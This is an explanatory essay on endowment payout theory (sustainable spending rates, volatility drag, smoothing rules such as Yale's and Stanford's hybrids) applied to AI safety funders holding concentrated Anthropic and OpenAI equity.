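# What endowment payout theory implies for the spending rates of AI safety funders

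## AI safety funders and the vocabulary of payout rules

An endowment is a pool of money that an institution invests to pay for its work over many years. A university with a $10 billion endowment might spend $500 million this year on scholarships and salaries, keep the rest in shares, bonds and property, and hope that the returns replace what it spent by next year. Charitable foundations work in much the same way, as do retired people with savings, on a smaller scale. A payout rule is a formula for deciding how much to take out each year, such as "spend 5 percent of the fund's value" or "spend what we spent last year, plus inflation."

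People who fund AI safety work (research and policy meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm) also have to decide each year how much to spend. Much of their wealth is in the shares of a few technology companies, and many of them think they may have only a short time in which their money can make a difference. Economists and financial planners designed the standard payout rules for institutions and households in a different position.

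### Why spending and investment are one decision

Write W for the value of a fund at the start of a year, C for what it spends that year and r for the return on what is left. The value at the start of the next year is then

(W − C) × (1 + r).

If a $100 million fund spends $5 million, the remaining $95 million has to earn about 5.3 percent to bring the fund back to $100 million. If it spends $20 million, the remaining $80 million has to earn 25 percent. The amount a fund spends therefore determines the return its investments must earn for the fund to hold its value.

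Investment results also affect the spending rate. Suppose the $95 million is all in one company's shares and the shares lose half their value. The fund falls to $47.5 million, and the same $5 million grant budget is now 10.5 percent of it. A board that approved 5 percent and left the choice of shares to somebody else is now spending at about double the rate it approved. A funder who plans to spend everything within three years can ignore the 5.3 percent, because it isn't trying to preserve the fund's value, but it would still lose half of its unspent money.

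### Five terms

The payout rate is the share of a fund's value spent in a year. Good Ventures, the largest private backer of AI safety, paid out $377 million in the year to June 2024, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. That was 4.8 percent of the $7.94 billion it held at the end of the year, or 6.4 percent of the $5.86 billion it held at the start. Both rates are correct, so a quoted payout rate means little unless the reader knows which fund value was used to calculate it.

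Volatility, written σ, is the standard deviation of a fund's yearly returns, which measures how widely they vary around their average. If returns follow a bell curve with an average of 7 percent and a σ of 15 percent, they fall between −8 and +22 percent in about two years out of three. With a σ of 50 percent, that range is −43 to +57 percent.

A drawdown is the fall in a fund's value from its last peak. Shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, closed their first day of public trading on November 19, 2026 at $97.17 and were at $87.64 two sessions later, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). A fund that held only these shares would have had a drawdown of 9.8 percent.

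A person's AI timelines are their probabilities for when AI will reach transformative capability, meaning the power to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. A hypothetical person might see a 30 percent chance of this happening by the end of 2028 and a 70 percent chance by the end of 2035. Timelines are awkward to use in a budget because they are a spread of probabilities rather than a single date.

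Committed spending consists of grants that a funder has promised and must pay whatever happens to the fund. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, describes a three-year, $68 million grant renewal for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Once promised, the grant requires about $23 million a year, even if the funder's assets halve.

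### Who holds the money

Good Ventures is the private foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It holds the assets, and Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, finds and recommends grants. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). American tax law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5 percent of their investment assets a year, but Tuna and Moskovitz do not seem to regard that as a target. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university center that studies philanthropy, that they try to "move faster to spend down our resources", a goal that trustees of a permanent endowment would not state.

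An outsider cannot work out the couple's present payout rate from the available figures, because their remaining assets are hard to estimate. The $7.94 billion dates from June 2024, and the foundation received $801 million in new contributions that year, according to ProPublica. The couple also invested early in Anthropic. In early 2025 they moved that stake, now worth billions, into a nonprofit that their spokesman declined to name, according to a New York Times article that Jacobine (2026) reproduces in part in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

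Not all of this money is for AI safety. Coefficient Giving also funds global health, farm animal welfare and biosecurity. For 2026 it has promised $1 billion to GiveWell, which recommends charities that work in poor countries, and it expects to commit about as much to AI safety. Gains on AI investments do not necessarily go to AI safety either. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that Coefficient Giving has promised such gains to a charity that buys mosquito nets.

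Anthropic's listing put a market price on three more pools tied to its stock. The most talked-about belongs to the company's seven founders, who have pledged to give away 80 percent of their personal equity. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, counts roughly 1.69 billion shares among them. The pledged 80 percent is about 1.35 billion shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price of $83. A month earlier, Sataua valued the same shares at $79 billion, using the price from the last private funding round.

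The $112 billion is too uncertain to budget for. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided on timing, amounts or recipients, as Canelakes reports. A lock-up also bars the founders from selling their shares for up to 365 days after the listing, although they may be able to sell some after about 180. Nobody has promised AI safety a share of the money, though it may well get one. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive, set out the pledge in January 2026, he gave the danger of extreme concentration of wealth as the reason.

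About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares under a program in which the company matches their pledges, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate of $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion in matching shares, at $95 a share. At $87.64 a share, the total is about $70 billion. Some of these shares sit in donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity. The donor gives the shares away permanently, takes the tax deduction immediately, and can advise the charity at any later time where to send the money. The law sets no minimum yearly payout for these accounts. Most employees face a lock-up of up to 180 days, and many cannot sell or donate most of their shares before spring 2027. After that, thousands of people will each choose a payout rate and a cause, most of them without a finance committee.

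Anthropic has contributed 846.8 million of its own shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a limited liability company that it wholly owns. The shares are 5 percent of the company's total and are worth about $74 billion at $87.64 each. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic explains that it chose this structure for the freedom to mix different forms of giving, and mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whom AI displaces. Anthropic keeps safety research within the company rather than the fund. Of all the Anthropic money, the fund least fits the label "AI safety funding". Anthropic has published no timetable for distributions.

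The fund's value can also rise faster than Anthropic's share price. The board may add another 2 percent of the company to the fund for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline, which press reports put at the $83 offering price. If the shares rose 50 percent to $124.50 and the board added the full 2 percent, the fund's stake would grow from 5 percent of the company to 7 percent, and its value would rise by a factor of 2.1. The terms do not provide for taking shares back if the price then fell, so a fund that had grown in this way would have more to lose.

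The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the maker of ChatGPT, is larger than any of these. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to obtain more. The foundation made about $41 million in grants that year, a payout rate of roughly 0.02 percent, though it had received the stake only in that year's restructuring. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, put the foundation's 26 percent holding at about $130 billion in October 2026. Because a private company has no daily share price, two estimates of the same stake can easily differ by $10 billion. The foundation's work includes what it calls AI resilience, which overlaps with AI safety, but also the use of AI to prevent and treat disease, according to Smith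 (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped found Skype, is an older but much smaller source of money. He was an early investor in Anthropic and gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is closer to a procedure for making grants than to an endowment. Organizations apply, a panel of evaluators recommends how to divide a sum, and Tallinn and a few other donors pay from their own wealth. The payout rate is therefore mostly Tallinn's decision. Because the grants go mainly to reducing risks from AI, this money can be counted as AI safety funding with far more confidence than the founders' pledge.

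### What separates these funders from a university

Suppose each of the large pools adopted a rate common among foundations and paid out 5 percent a year.

| Pool | Latest value | 5 percent of it | Limits on spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | $7.9 billion (June 2024) | $0.4 billion | Must pay out about 5 percent a year |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion (at $83 a share) | $5.6 billion | Revocable; lock-up of up to 365 days |
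| Anthropic employees' pledges and company match | about $70 billion (at $87.64) | $3.5 billion | Lock-up of up to 180 days; no minimum payout from donor-advised funds |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion (at $87.64) | $3.7 billion | No timetable announced |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion (December 2025) | $8.4 billion | Value lies in one company's shares and share rights |

The sum is more than $21 billion a year. If only a tenth of it went to AI safety, that would be about twice what Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Its expected commitment is a little over $1 billion, up from $168 million in 2024. A university can nearly always find another building to repair or another student to support, but AI safety is a small field, and its organizations need time to hire, train and plan. Coefficient Giving's team says that staff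 time, more than money, limits what it can do. The field's slow growth is a reason to start early, and Coefficient Giving argues that "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years". It is also a reason to doubt that a grantmaker could spend a sudden fortune well, however urgent the cause.

Universities and AI safety funders may also plan over different horizons. A university expects to be teaching in a hundred years, and its trustees try to leave their successors as much as they inherited. A funder with short timelines may believe that grants made after the early 2030s will come too late to change anything. But it cannot set its spending rate by dividing its money by the number of years left, because nobody knows that number. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety work thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, but acknowledges being uncertain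 and believes most of the team's grants would be worth making even if it takes much longer.

Finally, a university spreads its endowment over thousands of assets, while most of the money in the table depends on two companies. On November 23, 2026, the Nasdaq index rose by roughly 6 percent and Anthropic's shares fell by 1.4 percent, so a fund that held only Anthropic would have lost value despite a broad rise in technology stocks. Between the first day of trading and that Monday, the estimated value of the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match fell from $156 billion to $144 billion, a drop larger than the total Coefficient Giving has directed in its whole history.

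These funders therefore have a short and uncertain horizon, which is a reason for a payout rate well above 5 percent. Their assets are also volatile and concentrated, which makes any fixed budget risky, and their field is small and takes time to grow, which limits how fast they can usefully increase spending. What payout rate, and what rule for changing it, suits a funder in this position?

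## How much a permanent fund can spend

The payout rate is easiest to work out for a fund meant to last forever. A funder with a shorter horizon can usually spend faster, so the permanent rate is a useful starting point even for an AI safety funder who does not want a permanent fund.

### Tobin's principle

The best-known argument for preserving a fund comes from the Yale economist James Tobin (1974), in *What Is Permanent Endowment Income?* Tobin argues that trustees are "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present". They assume that their university will never close, and they owe its future students as much as its present ones, so they should spend only what the fund can pay out indefinitely. If an endowment pays for 100 scholarships today, it should still be able to pay for 100 in a century, despite inflation.

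Economists call this aim intergenerational equity. According to Alliance magazine, it is little known among people who work in philanthropy but influential among investment advisers. The law in every American state except Pennsylvania requires endowment spending to be consistent with preserving capital in the long run, according to *Portfolio Choice with Sustainable Spending* (Campbell and Sigalov, 2020). Norway's government may on average spend only its oil fund's expected real return (the return after inflation), which the fund's manager put at about 3 percent a year in 2020.

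Tobin also stated the principle formally, saying that trustees should have a zero rate of time preference, which means giving a benefit in 2126 the same weight as an equal benefit today. *Spending Like You'll Live Forever* (2021), a note from the investment adviser Elm Wealth, considers a case in which the only available investment is riskless and earns nothing after inflation. Trustees with no time preference would then never spend a dollar, because every dollar spent would leave less for somebody later. Few donors would want that, so "treat generations equally" needs a more exact definition before anyone can calculate a payout rate from it.

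### The average path and the typical path

A permanent fund that spends its expected real return each year may not hold its value, because a fund with volatile investments usually grows more slowly than its average return. For example, a fund whose investments earn an average of 5 percent above inflation may shrink in real terms if it spends 5 percent a year.

Take a $100 fund that spends nothing and each year either gains or loses 30 percent, with equal chances. Its average return is zero. But a good year followed by a bad one takes it from $100 to $130 and then to $91, and a bad year followed by a good one also ends at $91. For any volatility σ, the pair of years multiplies the fund by

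(1 + σ) × (1 − σ) = 1 − σ².

A fund that gains σ one year and loses σ the next ends the two years down σ², or about σ²/2 a year. At σ = 30 percent, that is 4.5 percentage points a year. The arithmetic return, μ, is the plain average of yearly returns. The geometric return, roughly μ − σ²/2, is the compound rate that a typical path achieves.

Now let the fund spend a fixed share s of its value every year. In the standard model, where each year's return is independent of the last, two growth rates follow:

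- the average value, taken over all possible futures, grows at μ − s;
- the median value, which half of the futures exceed, grows at μ − s − σ²/2.

The average grows faster than the median because a fund can lose at most everything it has but can gain many times that amount, so a few very large outcomes raise the average without raising the median. A fund can spend μ if it wants to hold the average steady, but only μ − σ²/2 if it wants to hold the median steady.

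In an ordinary university portfolio, the gap between the expected return and the sustainable spending rate is modest. Elm Wealth considers a portfolio with an expected real return of 5.1 percent and a volatility of about 14 percent. If the fund spends 5.1 percent a year, its median value falls by about 40 percent over 50 years, while spending 4.2 percent keeps the median level.

The gap can be much wider. In *Using Asset Allocation to Protect Spending*, the economist Philip Dybvig (1998) gives the example of a portfolio with a mean return of 10 percent, a standard deviation of 30 percent, inflation of 3 percent and spending of 4.5 percent. This spending rate passes the usual test, because the mean return is 7 percent after inflation and the average value therefore grows by 2.5 percent a year after spending. But σ²/2 is 4.5 points, and after subtracting it, the typical path falls by 2 percent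 a year.

| Years from now | Average real value (start = 100) | Median real value | Chance of being below the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 349 | 37 | 68% |
| 100 | 1,218 | 14 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 7 trillion | under 0.000001 | 98% |

The fund's real value tends to zero with probability one. The downward drift grows in proportion to time, while the spread from luck grows only with the square root of time, so the drift eventually exceeds the spread. Dybvig compares a claim on the fund's value in the far future to a lottery ticket. Betting the whole endowment on a horse race at fair odds would also preserve capital on average.

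The ruin is slow, though. After a century the fund still has a one-in-four chance of being ahead. A trustee who cared only about the next ten years might reasonably ignore the limit, but doing so would be hard to justify after promising a permanent scholarship.

Dybvig and Zhenjiang Qin developed the argument in *How to Squander Your Endowment*. In a summary of that paper, Dybvig calls the test practitioners typically use "fundamentally flawed". The fix is to limit spending to the geometric return, which in the example above cuts the permissible rate from 7 percent to 2.5 percent. Mork, Harang and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic spending and portfolio decisions with a soft social norm*, point out that the criterion in Norway's rule has the same defect, since a fund that spends its expected return keeps its expected value but still almost surely runs down.

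For a given payout rate s and expected return μ, the formula also limits volatility, since σ² can be at most 2(μ − s). With a real return of 7 percent and a payout of 4.5 percent, σ must stay below about 22 percent. *The Sustainability of Endowment Spending Levels* (Ho, Mozes and Greenfield, 2010) derives an upper bound of this kind for university endowments.

All of this assumes μ is known, but in practice it is the hardest number to estimate. Dybvig warns against estimating it from the American stock market, which people study partly because it survived and prospered. Dybvig cites data from 1921 to 1996 in which American shares returned 4.3 percent a year after inflation, compared with an average of 0.8 percent across all the countries in the sample. An endowment that planned on the American return and got the international average would have overspent by 3.5 percentage points a year.

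### Charging the fund for risk

Holding the median steady is still a fairly weak standard, because it gives a fund an even chance of being poorer in 50 years and doesn't limit the loss. At σ = 30 percent, a fund that spends exactly its geometric return has about one chance in six of ending the 50 years with less than 12 percent of its starting value.

Campbell and Martin (2025), in *Sustainability in a Risky World*, replace the median with a requirement that welfare never be expected to fall. They define welfare at any date as the expected benefit of all spending from that date onward, with later benefits discounted. Each generation can then expect to do at least as well as the one before, though this isn't guaranteed.

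To apply the condition, a funder needs to know γ, the diminishing-returns parameter, which measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. Doubling a budget halves the value of the next dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. A funder with a high γ is also averse to risk, because the dollars lost in a bad year would have done more good than the dollars gained in a good one. Elm Wealth uses a γ of 2.75, at which a person would be roughly indifferent between accepting and declining a coin toss that either raised their wealth by 25 percent or cut it by 15 percent.

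Campbell and Martin's condition leads to a payout limit in a few steps. If the fund always spends the same share of its value W, welfare is proportional to

W^(1−γ) / (1 − γ).

For γ above 1 this is a negative number that rises toward zero as the fund grows. In the standard model, the average of any power W^k grows at the rate k(μ − s) + k(k − 1)σ²/2. Putting k = 1 − γ and collecting terms gives

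(1 − γ) × (μ − s − γσ²/2).

Since 1 − γ is negative, W^(1−γ) stops growing, and welfare stops falling, only if the second bracket is zero or more. Therefore

s ≤ μ − γσ²/2.

The right-hand side is the certainty-equivalent return, the riskless return that the funder would accept in place of the risky one. The formula holds for any fixed portfolio and includes the simpler rules as special cases, giving the arithmetic return at γ = 0 and the geometric return at γ = 1.

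Campbell and Martin's main result applies to a fund that can also choose its portfolio. The best share to hold in the risky asset is its expected return above the riskless rate, divided by γσ². At that share, the deduction for risk is half of the portfolio's expected return above the riskless rate, so the sustainable payout is halfway between the riskless rate and the portfolio's expected return. In their example, the riskless rate is 2 percent, the risky asset returns 10 percent on average with a volatility of 20 percent, and γ is 2. The best portfolio is entirely in the risky asset, and the fund can pay out 6 percent. A funder who cannot choose the portfolio, perhaps because a lock-up prevents any sale, has to use the general formula, which can give a payout far below the riskless rate.

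A fund that follows this rule has to grow. In the same example it earns 10 percent and spends 6, so its average value rises by 4 percent a year. Risk accumulates with time, so later generations face a much wider range of outcomes than the present one and need a higher average to be equally well off in expectation. The growth therefore doesn't favor them. Most of them will do better than the present generation, but a very small number of disastrous paths lower their expected well-being. The reverse happens with Dybvig's vanishing endowment, where most futures are poor and a few huge fortunes raise the average.

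The analysis also shows that Tobin's principle is ambiguous. It could mean that every generation should have equal welfare, or that trustees should give equal weight to every generation's welfare (a zero rate of time preference). If invested money grows, trustees who weigh all generations equally will spend less now so that they can spend more later. Campbell and Martin show that such trustees would spend only 1 − 1/γ times the sustainable rate, or half of it at γ = 2. Elm Wealth's portfolio illustrates how much the payout rates under the two readings can differ.

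| Aim | Highest payout rate | For Elm Wealth's portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the average value level | μ | 5.1% |
| Keep the median value level | μ − σ²/2 | 4.2% |
| Keep expected welfare from falling | μ − γσ²/2 | 2.6% |
| Maximize total welfare, all generations weighted equally | (1 − 1/γ)(μ − γσ²/2) | 1.6% |

Every row describes the same investments, and a trustee could defend any of the last three rates as fair to the future, though the highest is more than two and a half times the lowest. A trustee who wanted certainty would face a stricter limit. Dybvig notes that nobody can guarantee perpetual spending above the riskless rate times the size of the fund. Elm Wealth assumes a real riskless rate of zero, which would make that limit zero.

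### Low interest rates and the temptation to take risk

A sustainable-spending rule can also change how a fund invests. In standard investment theory, how much risk an investor should take depends on the extra return on risky assets over safe ones, not on the level of interest rates. Campbell and Sigalov add the constraint that a fund must spend exactly its expected return each year, and find that a fund with γ above 1 then takes more risk as interest rates fall.

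When the safe return drops, an impatient board would like to keep spending and let the fund shrink, but the constraint doesn't allow it. The board can instead buy riskier assets with a higher expected return, which raises the amount it may spend today. This makes future spending more volatile, but the board discounts that volatility because it is impatient. Campbell and Sigalov call this shift to riskier assets "reaching for yield".

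In their main example, a fund has a risk aversion of γ = 3, and risky assets return 6 percentage points more than safe ones, with a volatility of 18 percent. If the fund could choose its spending freely, it would hold 62 percent of its money in risky assets at any interest rate. If it must spend its geometric return, it holds about the same share when the real riskless rate is 2 percent, but 76 percent when the rate is slightly below −0.9 percent.

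The real yield on long-term US government bonds fell from almost 4 percent to below zero between the late 1990s and 2020, and most of the university endowments and state funds that Campbell and Sigalov examined moved toward riskier assets over that period. Singapore's GIC was an exception. The evidence is suggestive at best, because other market conditions changed over the same years. Campbell and Sigalov also acknowledge that their measure of risk, the share of a fund outside cash and bonds, is crude.

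The choice between arithmetic and geometric returns also affects how much risk a board has reason to take. If the board may spend the arithmetic return, any increase in expected return adds to this year's budget, however much volatility comes with it. If it may spend only the geometric return, extra risk eventually reduces the budget, because σ²/2 rises faster than μ. Under Campbell and Martin's welfare condition, the best portfolio is the same with or without the constraint.

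AI safety funders mostly hold risky shares already, so low interest rates are unlikely to push them into much riskier investments. But a funder who ties the payout rate to the expected return on an AI company's shares faces a related temptation to become more optimistic about the company, since that alone can justify a larger budget.

### One volatile share

Suppose a fund holds only one company's shares, and σ is 60 percent. A 60 percent gain followed by a 60 percent loss turns $100 into $160 and then $64. The term σ²/2 is 18 percentage points a year, so the shares must return an average of 18 percent a year above inflation to keep the fund's median real value constant before any spending. If the expected real return is 15 percent, which would be excellent for most investments, the median falls by 3 percent a year even if the fund makes no grants.

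The next table uses a still more optimistic expected return of 20 percent after inflation and changes only the volatility.

| Volatility σ | Payout that keeps the average level | Payout that keeps the median level | Payout that keeps welfare from falling (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| 40% | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| 60% | 20% | 2% | none (−16%) |

At σ = 60 percent and γ = 2, a fund fails the welfare condition even if it spends nothing. To support a permanent payout of 5 percent at that volatility, the shares would need an expected real return of 23 percent under the median rule and 41 percent under the welfare rule. A board that looked only at the average return would conclude that it could spend a fifth of the fund every year forever at any of these volatilities.

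An AI company might return 23 percent a year for a while, but no company can do so permanently, so a fund cannot base a permanent payout on that return. If the return did continue, then after a 5 percent payout the fund's average value would grow by 18 percent a year, or about 8,000-fold in 50 years. The $74 billion in the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund would become roughly $600 trillion, several times the present yearly output of the world economy.

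The formula also leaves out sudden collapses, which are a serious possibility for a single company. Campbell and Martin's full model includes them. In it, a 2 percent yearly chance of losing 90 percent of the fund lowers the average return by only 1.8 percentage points, but at γ = 2 it lowers the sustainable payout by 18 points, which equals the σ²/2 term at 60 percent volatility.

Selling some of the shares can raise the sustainable payout even though it lowers the expected return. Suppose the fund keeps half its money in the volatile share, still with an expected real return of 20 percent, and half in a riskless asset that earns 2 percent, and rebalances whenever prices move. Its expected return drops from 20 to 11 percent, but its volatility drops from 60 to 30 percent, so the payout that keeps the fund's median value constant rises from 2 to 6.5 percent. Under the welfare rule with γ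 = 2, the best plan is to keep a quarter of the fund in the share and pay out 4.25 percent, halfway between the riskless 2 percent and that portfolio's expected return of 6.5 percent. For now, lock-ups prevent Anthropic's founders and most of its employees from making that trade.

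## Smoothing formulas and how slowly they react

A fund that spends a fixed share of its value each year passes every market swing on to the people it pays. If a funder gives away 10 percent of its fund every year and the fund loses half its value, the grant budget halves too, and a research group that has hired ten people may have to let five go. Universities have the same problem with salaries and scholarships, so most use a smoothing rule, which makes spending change gradually by tying it to past spending or past fund values.

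### Moving averages

The most common smoothing rule pays a fixed percentage of the fund's average value over several years. Write C for this year's spending, s for the target payout rate, W₀ for the latest fund value, W₁ for the value a year earlier, and so on. An average over n years gives

C = s × (W₀ + W₁ + … + Wₙ₋₁) / n.

Many universities use quarterly values instead. A typical example is Lake Superior State University in Michigan, whose draft *Investment Spending Policy* (2026) sets the payout at 5 percent of the fund's average value over twelve quarters. If the fund loses 24 percent in one quarter, the average at first falls by only 2 percent.

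A moving average protects the budget from brief market swings. It protects less against a long slump, because low values gradually fill the whole averaging window and spending falls too. Those cuts help preserve the fund. Cambridge Associates' *Spending Policy 2019* (2019) notes that rules tied to market value usually produce the largest changes in spending when markets turn.

### Inflation rules and the snake in the tunnel

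A board that cares most about steady budgets can ignore the market and raise last year's spending by the rate of inflation. Staff then know their budget years ahead, but the fund bears all the risk, and its payout rate climbs whenever its value falls. Kaufman and Woglom (2005) use numerical examples in *Modifying Endowment Spending Rules* to show that payout rates under a pure inflation rule tend to drift away from the appropriate level.

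The "snake-in-the-tunnel" rule limits this drift. Spending (the snake) grows with inflation as long as it stays between a minimum and maximum percentage of the fund's value (the tunnel). *Evaluating Spending Policies in a Low-Return Environment* (Wang, Chapman and colleagues, 2018) compares this rule with a moving average. It finds that the rule can make short-run spending cuts much less likely, and that a tunnel of 3 to 7 percent still preserves an endowment's real value in the long run.

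If spending starts at 5 percent of the fund, the fund can lose 29 percent or gain 67 percent before the spending rate leaves that tunnel. A diversified endowment may take many years to move that far, but a fund holding a single stock with 60 percent volatility would probably do so within two years.

### The Yale and Stanford hybrids

A hybrid rule mixes last year's spending, C₋₁, with the amount that the target rate would give:

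C = w × C₋₁ + (1 − w) × s × W.

The weight w determines how much of last year's budget carries over. According to Yale University's *Financial Report 2024–2025* (2025), Yale sets w at 80 percent and s at 5.25 percent. For W it uses the endowment's value at the start of the previous year, which is a year old when the budget begins. Yale then adjusts the result for inflation and taxes, and keeps it between 4.0 and 6.5 percent of that earlier value, also adjusted for inflation. These parameters may change, because Congress raised the tax on Yale's investment income from 1.4 to 8 percent, starting in July 2026, and the university expects its future spending to differ from the past.

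Stanford introduced the hybrid, according to Avery, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Endowment Spending Rules*. Its version, usually given as 60 percent of last year's spending and 40 percent of the target, is often called an optimal smoothing rule. A simple calculation shows in what sense a rule of this form can be optimal. Suppose a planner dislikes both missing the target T = sW and changing the budget, and chooses C to minimize

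(C − T)² + λ(C − C₋₁)²,

where λ measures how bad a change in the budget is compared with an equally large miss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

C = (λC₋₁ + T) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1.5, this is Stanford's 60/40 rule, and with λ = 4 it is Yale's 80/20 rule. Yale's weights suit a planner who considers a change in the budget four times as bad as missing the target by the same amount. That is plausible for a university with tenured professors and no end date. A funder who expects its money to lose most of its usefulness within five years should worry more about missing the target and use a lower λ.

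Amherst College smooths its spending twice, by adding 70 percent of last year's spending, adjusted for inflation, to 30 percent of an amount calculated from the endowment's average value over three years.

### Yale after a 40 percent gain

In the year to June 2021, Yale's endowment returned 40.2 percent. The university's accounts show how slowly that gain reached its budget.

| Year to June | Investment return | Endowment at year-end | Spending as a share of the endowment |
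|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 40.2% | $41.9 billion | 5.0% |
| 2022 | 0.8% | $41.1 billion | 3.8% |
| 2023 | 1.8% | $40.5 billion | 4.3% |
| 2024 | 5.7% | $41.3 billion | 4.8% |
| 2025 | 11.1% | $44.2 billion | 5.1% |

The payout rate fell by nearly a quarter the year after the gain, because the endowment had grown and the budget had barely changed. The 4 percent floor did not prevent this, since Yale applies it to an older, smaller endowment value. Spending then rose every year, although the endowment hardly grew until 2025. Yale still names the 2021 return as a cause of the 7 percent increase in 2025.

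Other universities are now starting the same process. *Harvard Endowment Soars to $68 Billion After 27 Percent Return* (Blonigen and Lee, 2026) reports that Harvard earned about 27 percent in the year to June 2026. Its $2.6 billion distribution was about 4.6 percent of the endowment at the start of the year but only 3.8 percent at the end, and Harvard cut its workforce in the same year. Bowdoin College earned 26 percent and expects the gain to give some help to next year's budget but to have its full effect only later, according to The Bowdoin Orient's *Endowment reaches record $3.6 billion after 26 percent return* (2026).

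Yale's policy is meant to delay changes in spending, and its report presents the budget increases during the endowment's flat years as a success. Yale's future students will benefit from whatever it didn't spend in 2022. An AI safety funder that expected 2022 to 2025 to matter most would have considered the same record a failure.

### How closely universities follow their rules

*The Interaction of Spending Policies, Asset Allocation Strategies, and Investment Performance* (Brown and Tiu, 2013) classifies the spending rules that more than 800 college endowments reported between 2003 and 2011. Depending on the year, 65 to 76 percent used a moving average, most often over three to five years. The next most common group, 5 to 11 percent, had no formula and let the board choose a rate each year. Hybr. rules and pure inflation rules each accounted for roughly 5 percent or fewer.

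Large endowments were more likely to choose hybrid rules. In 2011 the average endowment with a hybrid rule held $1.14 billion and paid for 18 percent of its institution's budget, while the average endowment with a moving-average rule held $327 million and paid for 8 percent. This fits the idea that smoothing is mainly meant to benefit employees, since an institution that relies heavily on its endowment has more jobs at stake when the payout changes.

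Endowments change their spending rules more often than the rules' long horizons suggest. Half of the endowments Brown and Tiu studied changed their policy at least once during the nine years, some as many as eight times, and about a quarter did in an average year. Brown and Tiu counted a new target rate as a change, but not a switch from a three-year to a five-year average, so their figures miss some changes to the smoothing. They were surprised by how often policies changed because, in the standard theory, an institution whose circumstances stay the same has no reason to change its rule.

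Boards can also leave the rule in place and spend more than it allows. After 2008, about one endowment in three made special appropriations, which are temporary payments on top of the normal payout. In the 2025 fiscal year, these made up 5.3 percent of the $33.4 billion withdrawn by the 657 institutions in the NACUBO-Commonfund survey.

*How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (Brown, Dimmock and colleagues, 2014) compared doctoral universities' payouts with what their own policies prescribed. Universities cut payouts below the prescribed level after bad shocks but followed their policies after good ones. The study calls this pattern "endowment hoarding" and found it especially where an endowment was close to its value at the start of the university president's tenure, perhaps because presidents don't want the endowment to shrink while they are in charge.

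Smoothing is supposed to protect budgets in a crash, but these universities abandoned it when their staff most needed it. An earlier version of the study, NBER's *The Effect of Endowment Shocks on University Operations* (2010), found that universities with more money in hedge funds, private equity and other hard-to-sell assets made larger cuts to faculty and secretarial staff. A grantee should therefore not treat a funder's smoothing formula as a promise, particularly if the funder holds shares it cannot sell.

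Avery and colleagues inferred spending rules from the tax filings of 187 wealthy private colleges between 2008 and 2022. They estimated the weights that best explained each college's spending, then simulated its endowment. The simulated final endowment was within 10 percent of the actual one for 83 percent of the colleges under the hybrid formula and 72 percent under a moving average. Among the colleges that the hybrid fitted well, the average weight on last year's spending was 53 percent, so the typical wealthy college adjusts considerably faster than it would under Yale's published formula.

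The same filings show that colleges treat gifts and investment gains differently. An extra dollar of gifts was associated with about 12 cents of extra spending the next year, while an extra dollar of investment gains was associated with less than 1 cent, rising to about 4 cents in the third year. Some donors probably intend their gifts for immediate use. But a funder whose shares have just risen sharply could also treat part of the gain like a new gift and spend it outside the formula.

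### When the fund falls by three-quarters

A smoothing rule that works well for a diversified endowment can quickly drain a concentrated one. Suppose a fund has been worth 100 for several years and spends 10 percent a year. Its shares then collapse, leaving it with 25, and it earns nothing for the next three years.

Under a three-year average, the first payout after the collapse is 10 percent of the average of 100, 100 and 25, or 7.5, which is 30 percent of the remaining 25. The fund now holds 17.5, so the next payout is 10 percent of the average of 100, 25 and 17.5, or 4.75. The third is about 1.8. In three years the fund spends about 14 of the 25, compared with 6.8 if it had paid 10 percent of its current value each year.

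| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total spent | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of current value | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 18.2 |
| 10% of three-year average | 7.5 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 14.1 | 10.9 |
| 80/20 hybrid, no cap | 8.5 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 21.5 | 3.5 |
| 80/20 hybrid, capped at 12.4% of current value | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.2 | 16.8 |

The uncapped hybrid cannot make its fourth payment, because the formula requires 4.8 and the fund has only 3.5. The last row adds a cap with the same ratio to the target as Yale's 6.5 percent cap has to its 5.25 percent target. The cap keeps the fund from running out, but it also removes most of the smoothing, since the budget drops by more than two-thirds in the first year.

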